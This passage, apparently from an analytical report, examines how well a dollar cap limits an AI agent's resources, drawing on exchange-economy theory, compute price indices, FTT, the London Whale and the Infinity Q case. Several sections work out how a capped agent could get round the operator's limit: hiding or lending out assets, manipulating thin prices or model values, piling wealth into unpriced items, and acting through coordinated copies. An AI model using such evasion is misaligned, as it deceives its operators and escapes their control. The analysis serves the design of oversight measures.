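Measuring the agent's size at prices it can move is circular, but this does little harm if the agent's influence is small to begin with. Suppose an agent at the cap can push prices down by 0.2 percent. That lets it hold about 0.2 percent more and place orders 0.2 percent larger. Under the square-root law, the larger orders push prices down by 0.2002 percent instead of 0.2, so further rounds add almost nothing.

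### Why a better exchange would not solve the problem

Economists have studied the influence of single traders in a simplified setting called an exchange economy. Each trader starts with some goods, known as an *endowment*. A rule then determines who ends up with what, based on everyone's stated preferences. The best-known rule is competitive pricing, under which everyone trades at prices that make the total demand for each good equal to its supply.

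A rule is *efficient* if no other distribution would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. It is *individually rational* if it leaves nobody worse off than keeping their endowment would. Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that with two traders, no efficient and individually rational rule is strategy-proof, so under any such rule someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

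Tierney (2019), in *On the manipulability of efficient exchange rules*, describes how others extended this result. For two traders, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial, so dropping individual rationality does not help much. Serizawa extended the impossibility to larger groups in 2002 for one common class of preferences. Tierney adds that in markets for one good and money where competitive pricing would leave everyone with some money, every case has manipulable cases arbitrarily close to it. Under a mild technical condition, the cases where honesty is always best form a negligible set. Jackson and Barbera (1995) showed in *Strategy-Proof Exchange* that the strategy-proof rules have people trade in proportions set in advance.

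In an ordinary market, traders state their preferences through their orders. A buyer who wants 100 units at the current price but bids for only 60, to keep the price down, is misreporting. An operator therefore can't expect even a well-designed exchange to remove every reason to influence prices.

The theorems do not show that traders usually manipulate prices when they can. Tierney cites a study of Finnish government bond auctions in which bidders could have used a simple form of manipulation, but the data did not fit the hypothesis that they did. Manipulation requires information and planning, which may take a software agent much less effort than a person.

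### Hiding and destroying goods

Traders can also influence prices through the goods they bring to market. Postlewaite proved in 1979 that any efficient and individually rational rule sometimes gives someone a reason to hide or destroy part of their endowment. Lahiri (2008), in *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments*, considers this a more realistic threat than lying about preferences, because lying successfully requires knowing a great deal about everyone else.

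Lahiri gives an example with small numbers. Two people each value their first two hours of processor time at $5 an hour and any further hours at $1. One owns six hours and the other owns none. The competitive price is $1. If the owner sells three hours at that price, they have $3 and three hours worth $11, for a total of $14.

If the owner destroys three hours first, only three remain and the price rises to $5. The owner can keep two hours worth $10 and sell one for $5, for a total of $15. The owner does better still by hiding three hours, selling two of the other three for $10, and then bringing out the hidden ones. That leaves the owner with four hours worth $12, for a total of $22. The buyer, who gained $8 from the honest trade, now gains nothing.

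*Manipulation via Withholding* (Yi, 1991) later showed that hiding remains a problem even if the rule is not individually rational. *Manipulation via endowments in exchange markets with indivisible goods* (Atlamaz and Klaus, 2006) found that no efficient rule prevents hiding when goods come in whole units, though some two-trader markets have efficient rules under which traders gain nothing by destroying their goods.

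Lahiri's owner hides hours from the buyer to raise the price. An agent under a cap can also hide hours, but it would hide them from the operator so that they don't count toward the cap, and it would prefer a low price for the hours that do count. For example, it could offer all six hours in the market, keeping the price at $1, while reporting only three to the operator. Destroying assets would also leave more room under the cap, but the agent would lose them, so the operator has little reason to object.

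An agent with a low B can still gain headroom under the cap by hiding resources from the operator. Each unreported hour frees headroom equal to its full measured value, even in a market so deep that the agent has no influence on the price. The operator therefore needs an inventory that doesn't rely on the agent's reports.

The inventory must also cover assets that the agent has left with someone else. Fujinaka and Wakayama (2025), in *Endowment manipulations involving population variations in object exchange problems*, study a trader who stays out of an exchange and then swaps privately with someone who took part. They prove that, in markets where each person owns one object, no individually rational rule always prevents such a pair from gaining. Their example is a hospital that keeps a patient and donor out of a kidney exchange and arranges its own swap later. A capped agent could similarly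 lend its assets to a partner before a reading and take them back afterwards.

### What changes in a large market

The impossibility theorems show that someone can gain, but not how much. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) proved in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* that under competitive pricing, the most any one trader can gain by manipulation shrinks toward zero as the number of traders grows, if one of two conditions holds.

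One condition is that the market grows by *replication*, which means copying the whole market so that there are twice as many traders of every kind, then three times as many, each with the same goods and preferences as the original. Each trader's share of the market then shrinks steadily. The other condition is *continuity*, and it applies to the market that the growing markets approach. In that market, a slight change in what people want must change the market-clearing prices only slightly.

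Having many agents does not ensure that a small one is unable to move prices unless one of these conditions holds. *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies* (Watt, 2022) gives an example. Suppose there are 1,000 units for sale and 1,000 buyers, of whom 999 want one unit each and would pay up to $1. The last buyer is flexible and wants 2 − p units at a price of p dollars. At $1 the flexible buyer wants one unit, so everything sells and the price is $1.

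Now suppose the flexible buyer claims to want one unit and to value it at a cent. At any price between a cent and $1, only 999 units sell, so the price has to fall to a cent or less, and the flexible buyer gets the same unit for almost nothing. This works just as well with a million buyers, because supply is fixed and nobody else would buy more at a lower price.

The trick fails if the whole market is copied 101 times, so that there are 101 flexible buyers. When one of them falsely claims to value a unit at one cent, the other 100 respond to the lower price by buying a little more. The price settles at 99 cents, so the liar gets nothing.

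Watt also shows that if every buyer's demand responds by at least a minimum amount to any price change, one trader's effect on the price is at most proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of buyers. A similar result holds on average if buyers each want one unit but value it differently. For example, with 1,000 buyers whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, one buyer can typically shift the price by about a tenth of a cent. A market for processor time might lack this protection on a day when capacity is fixed and most customers would switch to the same alternative at the same price.

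None of this work counts headroom as a gain. But the less an agent can move the price, the less headroom it can gain by doing so. The headroom per dollar of cost does not shrink, however, as the 1,000-unit example showed. A small agent may therefore still find it worthwhile to sell before a reading, though this would change its total only slightly.

As in Kyle's model, trades also reveal information, so even a trader with a tiny share of the goods can influence prices. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* (McLean, Peck and Postlewaite, 2004) describes producers who each make one of two kinds of widget. Only one kind will turn out to be useful, and each producer has a private hint that is right 80 percent of the time. A useful widget of the first kind is worth 25 to consumers, and a useful one of the second kind is worth 10. If there is only one producer and consumers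 trust it to follow its hint, then when the hint favours the second kind, the producer can sell that kind for 8 but could get 20 by making the first kind instead. With enough producers, one choice hardly changes what consumers believe, so following the hint becomes more profitable than ignoring it.

A lower B limits how much an agent can trade but not how much it knows. If an agent has built a dataset and sells a $50 licence to it unusually cheaply, other buyers may conclude that the data is bad. The price could then fall much further than a sale of that size would normally move it.

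### How low B would have to be

The square-root law gives a rough idea of which orders count as small. With a constant of 1 and a daily volatility of 2 percent, an order for 1 percent of a day's trading moves the price by about 0.2 percent. In a market that trades $100 million a day, such an order is worth $1 million.

Suppose an agent holds $1 million of this resource and wants to lower the measured value of its holding by selling some of it. It can lower the value of the units it keeps by at most about $770, which it does by selling a third of its holding. An operator could tolerate an error of that size.

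In a market that trades $10,000 a day, a $1 million order equals 100 days of trading. That is far outside the range in which the law holds, so the formula's estimate of a 20 percent impact is unreliable. The agent might raise the price many times over, or find nobody willing to sell.

Solving the formula for order size gives the largest order that keeps the impact below a chosen limit. The table again uses a constant of 1 and a volatility of 2 percent.

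| Trading per day | Impact below 0.1% | Impact below 0.2% | Impact below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $250,000 | $1 million | $6.25 million |
| $1 million | $2,500 | $10,000 | $62,500 |
| $10,000 | $25 | $100 | $625 |

Halving the permitted impact cuts the largest allowed order to a quarter of its size. The figures may be too low for busy markets, since the estimates of the constant from Tokyo and from Apple shares were below 1. They are probably too high for thin markets, where prices tend to be more volatile. At a volatility of 6 percent, the $100 in the bottom row becomes about $11.

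### Choosing the thinnest market

A joint cap lets the agent put all of B into any one resource on the price list, so B has to be small compared with the thinnest market on the list, even if the average market is large. Weretka notes that the usual argument for treating traders as negligible does not apply when there are few traders.

An agent that already has a large holding can gain headroom under the cap even with small orders. Suppose B is $1 million and the agent holds that much of a resource that trades $10,000 a day, perhaps because it made the resource itself. If the square-root law holds in this market, selling $1,000 worth lowers the price by about 0.6 percent, which frees about $6,300 of headroom. The agent would lose less than $10 even if the price recovered fully before it bought back what it sold.

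Some markets would need a very low cap. On Manifold, for example, $2 could move a price by 5 percentage points, so an agent might have to be limited to a few cents to keep its influence negligible.

The operator could instead keep a high B and add a separate limit for each resource, such as 1 percent of its daily trading volume. This would preserve most of the flexibility of a joint cap in deep markets. But the operator would have to know the true volume, and an agent could inflate the reported volume by trading with itself.

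### Trading more than B

The first step of the reply treats an agent's holdings as a limit on the size of its orders. But an agent with $1,000 of its own can borrow $9,000 and place a $10,000 order. A cap that counts assets without subtracting debts prevents this as long as the operator enforces it continuously. If the operator checks only once a day, the agent can borrow and repay between checks.

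Derivatives are harder to count. Suppose an agent signs a contract to sell $10,000 worth of processor time next month at today's price, and deposits $500. The contract has a market value of about zero when it is signed, so a cap in market value counts only the deposit. The dealer on the other side loses money if the price falls, and may protect itself by selling $10,000 worth of processor time today. The agent has then caused a sale twenty times as large as the amount that counts toward its cap. To prevent this, the operator would have to count the contract at the full value of the goods it covers.

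An agent can also trade far more than B without borrowing, because a cap on holdings does not limit turnover. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 cap buys $1,000 of processor time every hour, uses it all for paid work, and spends the earnings on the next hour's supply. It never holds more than $1,000, but it buys $24,000 of processor time in a day. If these purchases act like one large order, they move the price almost five times as far as a single $1,000 purchase. An agent that makes and sells a product every hour could push the product's price down in the same way. A spending limit would restrict the repeated purchases but not the repeated sales.

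### Many copies acting together

An operator can run many copies of one agent, each with its own cap. In a market that trades $1 million a day, a copy that sells $1,000 worth moves the price by about 0.06 percent. If 100 copies each sell that much on the same day, the price moves by about 0.6 percent.

The theorem about large markets assumes that each trader decides independently. Adding traders helps because each one then controls a smaller share of the market. But if the new traders are copies of the same agent with the same instructions, they may all choose to sell at the same moment, even without communicating. In that case, adding traders does not shrink the share of the market that moves together.

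A trader can gain by splitting an endowment with someone else, even when nobody lies about preferences. In an example from Thomson (2012), *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, a trader sells 80 units of one good for 40 units of another and ends up with 100 units of the first good and 80 of the second. If the trader instead gives half the endowment to an outsider with identical preferences, the two together sell only 60 units of the first good, because each wants to keep some. Its price doubles, so they receive 60 units of the second good. When they pool their holdings, they have 120 units of the first good and 100 of the second, more of both than the trader gets when trading alone.

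Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, warn that even when each trader in a large market has little to gain from misreporting, the outcome can be far from the competitive one if all traders do what is best for themselves. For a cap, this means that showing each agent to be nearly harmless on its own does not establish how far thousands of them would move prices together.

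The obvious remedy is to make all copies share one B. A single operator can do this because it knows which copies it runs. It is much harder if many companies run the same model under separate caps, because none of them can see the others' holdings.

### What a low cap costs

The low-cap reply works if every resource the agent may hold trades in a market that is deep compared with B, and a single B covers all the copies that might act alike. The operator also has to count debts and contracts in full, limit turnover, and keep its own inventory. These precautions may still not be enough if the agent has private information that other traders would infer from its orders.

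How low the cap B must be to meet these conditions depends mostly on the thinnest market. If that market trades $10,000 a day and the operator will accept an impact of 0.2 percent, B can be at most $100. At $2 an hour, that buys 50 hours of processor time and leaves nothing for data, software or cash. If 100 copies share the cap, each gets half an hour.

An operator who permits only resources with at least $100 million in daily trading could set B at $1 million, but the agent would then have to do without specialised datasets, unusual hardware and most contracts for human work. A low cap therefore suits an agent that runs small errands with common resources. An agent that needs millions of dollars' worth of varied resources has more power to move prices, and the operator cannot make it a price-taker without leaving it unable to do its job.

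## Resources with few trades or no market

A low cap works only for resources that trade in deep markets, and much of what an AI agent uses does not trade at all. A coding agent might have some cash, a few hundred rented processor-hours, a customer's private data, programs it has written, passwords to several accounts, and a reputation for good work. Only the cash and the processor-hours have anything like a public price.

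### From cash to reputation

Cash needs no valuation. Shares in a large listed company are the next easiest to value, because thousands of strangers trade identical shares every day. Rented computing power is harder to price. Many sellers advertise rates, but an hour in one data centre is not quite the same product as an hour in another. Private data is sold, but every dataset is different, so the price of one is little help in valuing another. Software that the agent wrote for its own use has usually never been on sale. Contracts normally forbid anyone to sell access to an account, and nobody can sell a reputation separately from the person or company that earned it.

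Accountants grade the evidence for a value in a similar way. International and American fair-value rules both use a three-level *fair value hierarchy*. A Level 1 input is an unadjusted quoted price for an identical asset in an active market, meaning one with enough trading to provide prices continually. Level 2 covers other inputs that outsiders can observe, such as the price of a similar asset, or of an identical asset in an inactive market. Level 3 covers inputs that outsiders cannot observe, such as a company's own forecast of what a dataset will earn.

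A valuation takes the level of the lowest-level input that significantly affects the result. If a company values 1,000 reserved processor-hours at sellers' advertised rates, the valuation is Level 2. If it then deducts 30 percent based on its own judgement that the location is inconvenient, the valuation drops to Level 3.

| Resource | Best evidence of its value | Probable level |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Its face amount | None needed |
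| Listed shares | Exchange price | 1 |
| Processor time by the hour | Advertised rates and indices | 2 |
| Processor time reserved for a year | Private contracts and surveys | 2 or 3 |
| Private data | Sales of different datasets | 3 |
| Software the agent wrote | Cost, or a forecast of earnings | 3 |
| Account access | Usually no lawful sale | 3 at best |
| Reputation and trust | No separate sale possible | 3 at best |

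The levels grade the evidence for a value, not its accuracy. A trader can push a Level 1 price up or down, and a Level 3 estimate may be right. The hierarchy applies only to assets that a company has to report at fair value. The international standard on intangible assets, IAS 38, forbids companies to include brands and customer lists they built themselves on their balance sheets. An operator who copied a company's balance sheet would therefore leave out most of the last rows of the table.

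### Prices for rented computing power

Nearly every agent uses computing power, and companies have recently tried to give it a public price. They usually price an hour on Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work. Silicon Data (2025) launched what it called the first daily index of H100 rental prices, using 3.5 million "pricing data points" from rental platforms. These can be advertised rates as well as completed rentals. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced a monthly index for one-year H100 contracts, based on a survey of sellers and buyers. SemiAnalysis checks the answers against transactions, some of which it helps arrange.

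The exchange operator CME planned to list futures, contracts that fix a price today for a later date, on Silicon Data's indices in October 2026. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), each contract would cover 730 hours of one GPU, about a month, and settle in cash rather than computing time. The US regulator, the CFTC, has delayed the launch twice. It worries about opaque prices and about manipulation in a market with a few dominant suppliers, so trading will probably not begin before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026).

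Other venues have moved faster. The cryptocurrency platform Helix has designed a non-expiring contract on H100 prices, and its *NVIDIA H100 Hourly Perp (H100)* describes a price feed that updates hourly. Reports differ on whether Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, already offers a product similar to CME's. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, says it does, while 金融界 lists Kalshi among the companies still developing one.

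Even the regulator, the CFTC, is unsure how many trades these prices are based on. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) asks the industry for trading volumes and numbers of counterparties, and gives none itself. The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that private deals between two parties account for most of the money. It cites an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 provided services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. Even in an industry this large, there may be few trades at public prices. An operator who wanted to limit an agent to 1 percent of daily trading would not know the daily volume needed to calculate that limit.

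An index of advertised rates can also move without any trades. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft the company has not yet approved, describes an index that averages the rates 15 providers advertise. No provider can have more than 25 percent of the weight. Each hour, the calculation drops any provider whose average rate has changed by more than 33 percent since its last accepted value, or differs from the median provider's by more than 60 percent.

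Suppose every provider charges $2 an hour, and one with the full 25 percent weight cuts its advertised rate to $1.40. The cut is 30 percent, so it passes both checks, and the index falls to $1.85. An hour later the provider cuts its rate by another 30 percent, to $0.98. This also passes, and the index falls to about $1.75. A holding of 1,000 hours now counts as about $1,750 instead of $2,000, although nobody has rented anything. The provider loses money only on customers who accept the cheap offer before it raises the rate again.

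An agent that only rents processors could not do this, but one that sublets them through a marketplace could do it on a smaller scale. The draft gives each eligible listing equal weight below the 25 percent limit, and it checks for unusual values in providers' averages, not in individual listings. The CFTC asks what would prevent a provider from influencing an index by changing its advertised rates, or by moving capacity to or from a platform whose trades count toward the index.

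Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that indices based on short-term rentals would probably attract manipulation, because they use small samples and are cheap to influence. Compute Desk has a commercial interest in the matter, since it supplies the index for a competing futures plan. But ordinary demand also seems able to move these prices quickly. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) found that the price of cheap GPUs on the marketplace Vast.ai stayed at $0.15 for six months, then rose by 90 percent within two weeks of the release of one cryptocurrency-mining program. The paper does not attribute the whole rise to the program, since general demand for AI was also growing.

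Even an accurate hourly price is only a rough guide to the value of an agent's holdings. Nobody can store an unused processor-hour, so an agent instead holds a reservation for future hours, often on privately negotiated terms. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) notes that an index may move differently from the rates a particular company pays.

### Old trades, related parties and no trades

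A resource's recorded price can be useless for a cap, sometimes because the last trade is old. Suppose an agent bought a dataset for $2,000 in March, and in June the only competing dataset went off the market. Buyers would now pay $20,000, but the recorded price stays at $2,000 until somebody sells a copy. The draft H100 index can also be out of date. If fewer than five providers pass its checks, CF Benchmarks republishes the previous value, and the draft sets no limit on how many hours in a row this can happen. An operator can refuse to use prices past a certain age, but then needs something to replace them.

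A recent price can be less reliable than an old one if the buyer and seller are related. An agent could sell a program to another copy of itself for $1, and the record would look like any other sale. 金融界 quotes finance professor Tomasz Piskorski warning that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand for computing power. Under the international fair-value standard, a company may use the price of a related-party trade only if it has evidence that the parties traded on market terms. For a unique dataset, that evidence may not exist, because there are no market terms to compare the trade with.

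In other cases no trade is allowed. For example, a company gives an agent a login to its accounting system under a contract that forbids the agent to pass it on. More frequent price readings or a search for independent buyers would not help. Criminals do sell stolen logins, but their prices depend on what a thief could do with the access and on the risk of getting caught, so they would be a strange basis for limiting an agent that has permission to use the system.

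### FTT and the price of a small float

The *float* is the part of an asset that the public can trade. When one owner holds most of an asset, trades in a small float can set the value of everything the owner keeps. This happened with FTT, a token that gave its holders discounts on trading fees at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that created it. Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, which held a lot of FTT.

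In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on an Alameda balance sheet for the end of June. It listed $14.6 billion of assets, including $3.66 billion of "unlocked FTT" and $2.16 billion of "FTT collateral". Together these made up 40 percent of the total and exceeded the market value of all the FTT in public circulation. At a price of about $25, they represented about 230 million tokens, so each $1 rise in the price of FTT added about $230 million to Alameda's assets.

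The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in a December 2022 complaint that Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, bought large quantities of FTT on the open market at Bankman-Fried's direction to prop up its price. According to the complaint, the purchases inflated the value of the collateral behind Alameda's borrowing of FTX customers' assets. Ellison pleaded guilty to related criminal charges.

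On November 6, 2022, the head of Binance, a rival exchange to FTX, announced that Binance would sell its large holding of FTT. The price of FTT fell from about $22 to under $5 within three days, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. In early 2024 the bankruptcy court valued claims based on FTT at zero.

Alameda benefited from a high price, but a small float can also hold a value down. Suppose an agent compiles a dataset and creates 1,000 licences that serious buyers would pay $50 each for. The agent sells five to strangers for $1 each and keeps the rest. If the operator multiplies the latest price by the quantity, the remaining 995 licences count as $995 instead of $49,750. The agent has given up at most $245 in revenue. A rule against related-party trades would not apply, because all five buyers were independent.

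### What a sound price leaves out

Even if every resource had a deep market that nobody could manipulate, its price would measure only what one more unit is worth to the *marginal buyer*, the one who is barely willing to pay, and not what the whole holding lets its owner do.

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that water is extremely useful but can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond has little practical use but can be exchanged for a great deal. Economists in the 1870s explained the difference by looking at the value of the last unit bought. Suppose a household values its first barrel of water each day at $100 and the next four at $50, $20, $5 and $1. If water costs $1 a barrel, the household buys all five, for a market value of $5. If it lost them all, it would lose $176 worth of benefit. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last buyer pays thousands of dollars, but most owners could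 lose theirs with little practical difficulty.

Market prices are still reasonable weights for water. Anyone with $5 can buy the same five barrels, so a cap should count the barrels and the cash equally. However, an agent may be able to use $5 worth of resources to do things worth more than $5.

The problem is more serious for resources that money cannot replace. Many software companies sign their updates with a secret key, and customers' computers install only updates with a valid signature. A certificate for such a key typically costs a few hundred dollars a year. An agent that holds a company's key and can reach the server that sends out the updates could install any program on every customer's machine. If the operator values the key at $300, the price of its certificate, an agent under a $1,000 cap can hold the key and still have $700 left for other resources. An agent with $300 in cash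 could not buy the same access, because it could only get a certificate in a different name, which those computers need not accept.

Copying makes the price even less informative. One more copy of a password is worth nothing to someone who already has it, however much the password unlocks. The same is true of data and software. An operator also has to decide whether an agent with 100 copies of a program holds 100 units or one, and the formula for the joint cap doesn't specify how to count copies.

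A weighted sum also fails to account for resources that are more useful together. A key to an idle computing cluster and a program to run there are each of little use to an agent without the other, but the sum gives each the same weight whether or not the agent has both.

### What to count when there is no price

The operator still has to assign a value to each unpriced resource or forbid it. The easiest value is zero, but this gives the agent a reason to keep its wealth in unpriced resources. Suppose an agent has $1,000 in cash under a $1,000 cap. It pays people $900 to compile a private dataset, and its measured total falls to $100. It then earns another $900 and does the same. After ten rounds, it owns data that cost $9,000 and is still within the cap. It may be able to trade the data directly for computing time or use it to earn more.

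This can happen without the agent intending it. An agent that writes software all day will accumulate unpriced programs whatever its instructions, and if the cap values those programs at zero, their growth will never count toward it.

Forbidding unpriced resources closes the gap, but it also rules out most useful work. A coding agent could not keep the code it wrote. A travel agent could not log in to a customer's airline account, and a research assistant could not keep private notes, because they are a small dataset with no market. The agent could hold only cash, listed securities and perhaps some processor time, which suit trading better than an assistant's work.

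As a compromise, the operator might give every unpriced item a high default value, such as $2,000, unless someone produces good evidence that it is worth less. When the operator knows little about an item, the error then usually makes the cap too strict rather than too loose. The agent has a reason to discard access it no longer needs, and people who want the agent to have more resources have a reason to find proper valuations. The agent also cannot change the default through its trades.

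Bank regulators use a similar approach. In a 2022 standard, the Basel Committee, which sets international rules for banks, gave a risk weight of 1,250 percent to crypto assets that do not qualify for milder treatment. Banks need capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and 8 percent of 1,250 percent is 100 percent, so a bank must have at least a dollar of capital for each dollar of such an asset. The rule discourages banks from holding these assets but does not ban them. However, the calculation starts from the dollar value of the bank's holding, and an operator has no dollar value for a login.

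A high default takes up room under the cap that the agent needs for ordinary work. With a default of $2,000 per unpriced item and a cap of $10,000, an agent can have at most five such items, even if it has no cash. If a routine job requires 12 logins and three datasets, the operator has to raise the cap to at least $30,000. This loosens the limit on everything that does have a price, so an agent that needs none of those items could hold $30,000 in cash.

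A default also gives the agent new ways to lower its total. If the default applies per item, the agent can merge ten datasets into one file and count them once. If a recorded sale replaces the $2,000 default, a sale to a friendly buyer for $1 removes $1,999 from the total, so the operator has to be strict about which sales count as evidence.

No single default value suits both a newsletter login and a key that can install software on thousands of computers. At $2,000 each, the login takes up far too much of the cap and the key far too little. A default high enough to exclude the key would also exclude the login. An operator can keep the most powerful credentials out of the sum and decide on each one separately, but must then judge what each credential lets the agent do, which the money cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

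## Values calculated from models

Anyone who wants to replace the $2,000 default for an unpriced item with a lower figure has to calculate one, because there are no sales to base it on. The result is a *mark-to-model value*, derived from a model and its assumptions instead of a market price. Banks and investment funds have long reported such values, and their experience shows how much a figure can change when the person calculating it gains from the result.

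### How a model produces a value

The valuer first chooses a model, such as one that adds up the income an asset will bring in. Its inputs are the amount of income, how long the income will last, and a *discount rate*, the yearly return a buyer would demand for waiting and taking the risk. The valuer then *calibrates* the model by adjusting the inputs until it reproduces the prices of any relevant trades, and reports the resulting value.

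At a discount rate of 10 percent, $100 due in a year is worth $90.91 today, because $90.91 grows to $100 at that rate. If an asset pays C dollars a year forever and the discount rate is r, adding up all the discounted payments gives

value = C / r

An asset that pays $100 a year forever is worth $1,000 at a discount rate of 10 percent and $800 at 12.5 percent. For a dataset or a program with no comparable sales, a valuer could defend either rate, and also has some discretion over the other inputs.

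| Assumptions | Value |
|---|---|
| $100 a year forever, discounted at 10% | $1,000 |
| $100 a year forever, discounted at 12.5% | $800 |
| $90 a year forever, discounted at 12.5% | $720 |
| $90 a year for ten years, discounted at 12.5% | $498 |

None of these changes looks extreme, but together they halve the value.

Calibrating a model to a recent sale price still leaves a choice of assumptions, and that choice can change later valuations. Suppose someone bought the asset last month for $1,000. If income grows at a rate g, the formula becomes C / (r − g). With C at $100, a valuer who assumes a 10 percent discount rate and no growth gets $1,000, and so does one who assumes a 12 percent rate and 2 percent growth. If growth then turns out to be zero, the first valuer still reports $1,000, but the second reports $833.

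A manipulated price can also enter the model through calibration. Suppose an agent owns this asset and a similar small one that earns $10 a year and is worth $100 at a 10 percent discount rate. If the agent sells the small asset for $50, the sale implies a discount rate of 20 percent. A valuer who applies that rate to the large asset cuts its value from $1,000 to $500. The agent has given up $50 to gain $500 of headroom under the cap.

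### Different values for the same loan

The largest recent body of evidence on model values comes from private credit, loans that funds and other nonbank lenders make directly to companies. These loans rarely trade. US registered funds held about $270 billion of them in December 2025, up from $170 billion five years earlier, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

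In May 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, described the usual method of valuing a fund's loans. The valuer calibrates a model when the fund makes the loan, then uses it to project and discount the borrower's payments. The valuer later adjusts for the borrower's performance and market conditions. Most funds value their loans only about once a quarter, because each valuation costs money.

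Several funds often hold parts of the same loan, so their valuations can be compared. Bloomberg's *Apollo, KKR See Record-Wide Gap on Valuing Stressed Private Loan* (2025) found that one fund valued a loan to the software company Medallia at 77 cents per dollar lent, while another valued it at 91. The Star's *Flawed valuations in private credit boom* (2024) gives two wider gaps. The last column of the table shows how much more of a loan an owner could hold under a cap if the operator used the lowest value instead of the highest.

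| Borrower | Lowest value (cents) | Highest value (cents) | Extra holding under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medallia | 77 | 91 | 18% |
| Magenta Buyer | 46 | 79 | 72% |
| HDT | 49 | 85 | 73% |

These cases are extreme, and Bloomberg notes that large differences are still rare. A gap of five points may be more typical. EnterpriseAM reports that the investment firm Pimco argued this was the average difference between managers' values for the same loan at the end of 2025. For a loan valued at around 90 cents on the dollar, a gap of that size would let an owner hold about 6 percent more.

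A gap does not prove that anyone slanted a value. Two managers can use the same method and still disagree because they compare the loan with different bonds or judge the borrower differently, as S&P Global (2026) points out. One may also have spoken to the borrower's management last week, and the other months ago. Houlihan Lokey's *Understanding Fair Value in Private Credit* (2026) argues that neither value is then wrong, given what each manager knew. The argument is sound, although Houlihan Lokey sells valuations and so has an interest in this view.

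However, managers have a motive to slant these values. The FSB warns that they may delay or spread out bad news to make a fund look stable. *Private credit roundup* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) describes a gap between the values that funds report and what investors may have to accept to get out quickly, though part of any such discount comes from selling quickly. Authorities are now looking for misconduct. According to *Valuations under the microscope* (Bucak, 2026), the US Justice Department has opened an investigation into a major listed lender, and Britain's financial regulator has warned of a breakdown in trust.

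Valuations would probably differ more for an agent's own products than for loans. A loan contract states what the borrower owes and when, which limits how much the loan can be worth. Nothing similar limits the value of a program that might earn $100 a year or $100,000.

### The London Whale

The clearest documented case of slanting valuations within an acceptable range comes from JPMorgan Chase. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The portfolio had a net face value of $157 billion, and the press called the trader behind it the London Whale. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the events from nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges.

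Dealers quoted a bid and an offer for each contract, so the traders did not need an elaborate model. They only had to choose the price in that range that best represented fair value. At the start of the year they usually chose one near the midpoint, but as losses grew, they chose prices closer to whichever end made the losses look smaller. The bank's Controller later examined the month-end prices of 18 positions. In January most were close to the midpoint, and in February five were noticeably away from it. At the end of March, 16 were exactly at the favourable edge of the range, one was almost there, and one was outside the range.

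Small changes mattered because the positions were large. In one index, a change of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) was worth nearly $50 million. By March 31 the traders' choices had hidden $512 million of losses, so they reported a loss of $719 million for the quarter instead of about $1.2 billion. The hidden amount was about 0.3 percent of the portfolio's net face value and more than 40 percent of the $1.2 billion loss.

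The Subcommittee found trades by the office at or near the end of March in eight of the 18 positions, and the price of every trade was closer to the midpoint than the value the office reported. In one case the traders reported 110.75 when the midpoint was 112.25 and they had just traded at 113.

Three sets of reviewers accepted the values. The office's valuation group allowed prices to differ from the midpoint by a set tolerance. The Controller corrected about $17 million of the difference and called the office's practices consistent with the industry's, and the outside auditor agreed. In July the bank restated its results, adding $660 million of losses. It did so after its investigators heard recordings in which the traders disparaged their own figures, and it might have kept the original values without them.

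The same office also had to stay within risk limits, and for these it wanted low estimates, as a capped agent would. One limit applied to *value at risk*, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. In January 2012 the portfolio broke this limit. The office hurriedly adopted a new model that halved the measured risk, which ended the breach and let it trade more. For a given mix of contracts, value at risk is proportional to the portfolio's size, so halving the estimate lets the portfolio double under the same limit. The bank later found calculation errors in the new model and withdrew it in May. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

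The pressure for lower figures came partly from the bank, which had told the office in December 2011 to reduce its risk-weighted assets, and with them the capital the bank needed. The office's lead analyst then looked for the way of categorizing trades that would give the lowest total, with help from the bank's own analysts. An operator that profits from its agent's work could likewise prefer a low valuation, especially if a regulator or insurer had imposed the cap.

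### Infinity Q

James Velissaris, the founder of the investment firm Infinity Q, interfered with the model itself. His two funds held privately negotiated contracts on how much share indices would fluctuate. He told investors that an independent pricing service valued the contracts, but according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), he chose the service's model for each one, entered the terms, and selected the data on expected volatility. He could also open and edit the code of some custom models.

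The SEC alleges that he misused all of these powers. Some of the contracts counted an index's fluctuations only on days when the index was between two bounds. For one contract, the code checked that the index was above 2,333.8 and below 3,667.4. Velissaris changed "and" to "or". Every number is above 2,333.8 or below 3,667.4, so the model counted every day. When SEC staff changed the word back, the contract's value fell by about $5 million.

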